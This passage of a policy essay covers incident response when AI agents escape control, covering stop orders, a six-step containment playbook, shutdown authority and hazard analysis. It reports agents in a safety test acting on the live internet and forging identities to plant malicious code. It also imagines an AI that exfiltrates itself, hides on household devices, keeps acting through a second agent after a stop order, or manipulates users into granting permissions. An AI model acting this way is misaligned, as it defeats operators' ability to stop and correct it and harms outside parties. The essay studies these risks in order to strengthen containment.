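**Halting.** NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) tells operators to build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. But an acknowledged order to stop doesn't prove that the activity has stopped. In the opinion article's hypothetical case, a military operator suspends an AI's authority to redirect shipments and the screen confirms it, but a second agent that the AI had put to work keeps issuing changes through another service.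 Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which staff tell agents to stop and then check that the agents can no longer reach any system. Staff should also run the drill with agents working as a team, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

Many companies that wrote to NIST about AI agents want each agent to have a verifiable identity and limited permissions, which software could revoke at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026). Revoking access that quickly may be difficult in an organization with old, tangled systems. In May 2026, CISA learned that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that the agency had no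 playbook for a cloud incident and had to write one during the response. Replacing the keys took longer than CISA expected because its systems connected to those of so many partners.

**Communicating.** Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more tools or permissions. A forged message from a manager could trick a responder in the same way, so staff should confirm unusual orders by calling back on a number they already have. Responders also need a way to receive warnings from strangers. The security researcher who found CISA's leaked keys sent nine emails that nobody answered, and the agency learned of the leak from a reporter.

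**Keeping evidence.** CISA's August 2026 logging guidance classed the output of AI tools as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Responders may therefore use an AI's summary of a log to work faster, but they have to keep the log itself and limit who sees it. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's workshop said the prompts and outputs investigators want to keep may contain sensitive information.

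**Running without the AI.** Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organizations to draw up one decision tree before an incident, showing what they can isolate without breaking their own operations and the consequences of doing nothing. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that government leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown when it is necessary if they know the country can get through it.

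These functions can conflict. Switching off a machine can erase whatever was in its memory, and a hospital may need an hour to change to paper. Farley's designers settled such conflicts by setting an order of priority. The list may also have gaps, as theirs did. For example, it does not cover physical machinery that an AI has left running, or people who act on something the AI told them.

### One playbook against three threats

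Suppose a developer has a one-page playbook. Staff start it when an agent acts outside its permitted limits, continues after an order to stop, or loses its monitor, or when a credible outsider reports any of these. They then take six steps:

1. **Stop** the agents involved and pause similar ones.
2. **Cancel** every credential those agents could use.
3. **Move** the response to phones and accounts that no AI can reach.
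4. **Save** the logs and a copy of the model where agents cannot alter them.
5. **Switch** essential services to people or an unrelated system.
6. **Warn** outside organizations that may be affected.

The playbook is invented, and so are the verdicts in the table, although they draw on the incidents and proposals of 2025 and 2026.

| Step | Agents under test reach outside systems | Copies run on computers the developer does not control | A widely deployed model misbehaves everywhere at once |
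|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Works | Fails for the copies | Works, but may do serious harm |
| Cancel | Works for the developer's credentials; fails for any stolen from a victim | Works in part, by shutting the copies out of the developer's systems | May do harm by locking out customers |
| Move | Works, at little cost | Works, and matters more | Works, unless the backup channel uses the same model |
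| Save | Works | Works for tracing the escape; fails to record what the copies do now | Works for a sample, but raises privacy problems |
| Switch | Rarely needed | Rarely needed at first | Works if staff have practiced, and should come first |
| Warn | Works if the logs identify the victims | The most useful step, if the warning reaches whoever runs the computers | Works only if it tells customers what to do |

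Testing by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026 produced an incident of the first kind. According to the Eurasia Review article, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval, but the project's maintainer refused it. When staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was a fairly easy case, and the steps in the first column would have suited it well, because staff had deliberately allowed internet access and the agents had not directly broken out of the secure environment.

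If copies of the model have escaped, the developer can carry out all six steps correctly and leave the emergency almost unchanged, because it can stop only its own agents. The saved copy may help researchers predict what the escaped copies will do, but it is also one more copy to guard. The best chance of containment is probably early, in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when the system is operating independently but has not yet spread. A cloud company could still switch off the machines if it knew which ones the system was using. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that this works only if the authorities can reach the computers involved, and a capable system might have moved to ordinary people's devices. Somani and colleagues also warn that containment may be ineffective once a system has gained control of significant resources.

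The playbook becomes dangerous under the third threat, because responders who do not know how far the problem reaches may cause the excessive shutdown that Japan AISI warned about. Suppose a model sorts 100,000 emergency calls a day and starts to misdirect 2% of them, and human dispatchers can handle only 60,000. Switching the model off would prevent 2,000 errors a day but leave 40,000 callers waiting. If dispatchers instead took 60,000 calls and the model kept the rest, about 800 calls would be misdirected and nobody would wait. A full shutdown would be the better choice only if a misdirected call were more than 50 times as harmful as a delayed one. The example assumes that dispatchers make no mistakes, but it shows why "stop" cannot always be the first step.

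Two questions at the top of the page would fix much of this: whether every copy of the model is on machines the developer's staff control, and whether anyone needs the model running in the next hour. If some copies are elsewhere, staff first warn whoever runs those machines. If people depend on the model, staff start the fallback before stopping the model in stages. Neither question depends on what caused the problem or whether the AI is hostile. The developer can prepare much of the answer to the second question in advance, but the first is harder because the developer may not know that a copy exists.

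### How much can anyone authorize in advance?

If a responder has to ask permission to stop an agent, the answer may come too late to help. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a written policy that sets out responses to "defined scenarios", along with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. Automatic enforcement is quick, but it works only for those scenarios. A rule to shut down any agent that sends more than ten gigabytes to an unknown address would miss an agent that sent nine gigabytes, or one that emailed a false tip to the police.

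A broader trigger, such as "the system appears unsafe", would cover all of these. It would also lead staff to stop harmless systems and give managers or officials a pretext to switch off a service they disliked. Automation makes false alarms worse because nobody is there to question them. Gruetzemacher therefore considers automatic circuit breakers mostly unsuitable for shutting down power or other critical infrastructure, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

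Planners can reduce this tension by setting broader triggers for actions that could do less harm. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require a developer to notify a government agency within 24 hours of any event that weakened its case that a system was safe for national security. This trigger is very broad, but a false alarm would do little harm because the trigger leads only to a notice. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment if it thought that appropriate. For containment, Gruetzemacher suggests a threshold roughly proportional to the damage containment would do.

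The rule for leaving a plan applies here too. Using the earlier figures, responders should stop a system when the chance that it is rogue exceeds 20%. If they can undo the stop within minutes, so that a needless one does 5 units of harm instead of 25, the threshold falls to just under 5%. An organization that makes its actions easier to reverse can therefore let people act on weaker evidence.

Narrow, reversible and time-limited authority might look like this, with invented time limits:

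| Who may act at once | What they may do | When someone else must review it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer on duty | Stop agents under test | Within four hours |
| The company's head of safety | Return a deployed model's users to its previous version | Within a day |
| A named government official | Order a data center to isolate specified machines | Within three days, by a judge |

A time limit on containment seems to conflict with Gruetzemacher's rule that containment should last until responders have neutralized the threat, because a hostile system might wait for the limit to expire. The two are compatible if responders must make a new decision at the deadline and nothing reconnects automatically. He also suggests that systems return in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them.

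He is less convincing about what to do when nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure. He raises the possibility of protocols that would shut the infrastructure down by default. But a storm or an ordinary network failure can also cut people off, and such a protocol could then turn a communications failure into a national disaster. Disconnecting by default makes sense for a laboratory's test agents, where a mistake means losing a day of work.

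### Finding assumptions that nobody has tested

Even a well-designed playbook depends on assumptions that seem too obvious to write down, such as that someone has the authority to give the order. Engineers in other industries look for these assumptions with *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could do harm. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (June 2026) applied three hazard-analysis methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They chose methods for finding harm that arises from how parts interact, because people can lose control of a system even when none of its parts has failed.

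In an analysis called STECA, developers' published safety policies were treated as descriptions of a machine to establish who was supposed to do what. The analysis found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The policies mentioned the power to pause or restrict a system without naming anyone who held it. One named role could expand a model's use before an audit was complete, but none could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally, but whoever runs the six-step playbook needs to know before the first step whose orders count.

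Another method, STPA, treats an organization as a set of controllers that give orders and receive feedback. One unsafe action it identified was ordering an agent killed only after it had done harm. The safety team might recognize the problem but wait for internal approval, or the warning might sit in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues also question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for an agent that works quickly; an agent making one change a minute would make 30 in that time.

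STPA's standard questions are easy to apply to the playbook. Analysts ask what happens if nobody gives an order, if someone gives it when they should not, if it comes at the wrong time, and if it ends too soon. A team working at a desk could have asked these questions about "stop" and found the problem with the emergency calls from the second question and the problem of copies that wait for the restrictions to end from the fourth.

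The remaining method, FRAM, is used to find trouble that builds up in ordinary work. Staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, exceptions to the rules accumulate, and reviewers have more code to read. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. A new model can also make a monitor out of date overnight, because engineers tuned the monitor to the old model. A playbook that passed its drill in March may therefore fail in June, even though nobody has edited it.

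Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that what they describe happens at a real company. Different analysts would have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. Carlucci and colleagues also declined to estimate probabilities, because a catastrophic loss of control has never happened and there is no data for calculating a rate. Their results are best used as a list of things to check.

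Intelligence agencies also test assumptions with a method called *indications and warning*. Analysts write down what they would expect to see before an attack, such as troops leaving their barracks, and then watch for those signs. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend that operators set clear indicators for incidents and near-misses. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs for loss of control. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

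Writing the list can be useful even before anyone has agreed on the signs. A team could ask how it would find out about each threat. If its members cannot name any sign that would reveal a copy of the model on someone else's computers, the playbook relies on them learning of the copy some other way. They should also name a person who has to respond to each sign, because OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack and did not act on them.

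### Where the comparison with other emergencies breaks down

Unlike a flood, a hostile AI might adapt to each step of the response, and it might read the playbook first if the playbook is on a network it can reach. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that hides pieces of itself on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when governments seem to be relaxing their controls. Military planners have always faced opponents who adapt, but unlike most of those opponents, a hostile AI might be running on the defender's own computers.

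Gruetzemacher's main reply is to rely on limits that cleverness cannot overcome. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, with the check built into the hardware. Power stations could have switches that a person must operate by hand. Planners can also publish who has authority and keep other details secret, such as where the decoys are. These measures would not stop an AI from persuading someone to throw the switch for it.

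He also argues that credible preparations would deter a hostile system by making a takeover harder to plan. This claim is more speculative, because it assumes that the system weighs risks much as a cautious government would. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks.

Events may also move too fast for anyone to improvise. NIST concluded after its workshop that conventional ways of organizing a response "may fracture". The usual answer is to automate the first steps, as reactors do when they shut down within seconds, and leave the rest to people. Developers can also limit how many actions an agent may take per minute, which gives people more time but slows the work. But automation doesn't help if people lose control over years, as institutions come to depend on AI and people forget how to do the work. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture",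 and there may never be a moment during it when anyone would think to use a playbook.

The responders may depend on the AI they are trying to stop. It may draft their messages and search their logs, and it may have written the code meant to shut it down. Carlucci and colleagues point out that as an agent adds code and tests to a company's systems, its judgments gradually become the standard for checking its later work. Using a model from another developer helps, provided the two do not run in the same data center or miss the same problems. Regular practice without any AI is a more reliable safeguard, though it is expensive and staff may resent it.

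Finally, organizations have little experience to learn from. A carrier's crew sees thousands of landings in a deployment, whereas most organizations have never had an AI control incident. Exercises can partly substitute for experience. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes a series of exercises that RAND built around a robot insurgency, and In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about an AI failure in a high-stakes setting. Players in such games can discover that nobody knows who is in charge, but not how a real model would behave, because the organizers decide what the model does.

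Drills on real equipment are less imaginative, but their results are harder to dispute. A report by The Future Society (2026), a policy organization, on a 2025 roundtable in Athens includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". An organization can check whether that is true of its own playbook by switching off an AI service for an hour on an ordinary working day, with people standing by to restore it, and recording which tasks stop.
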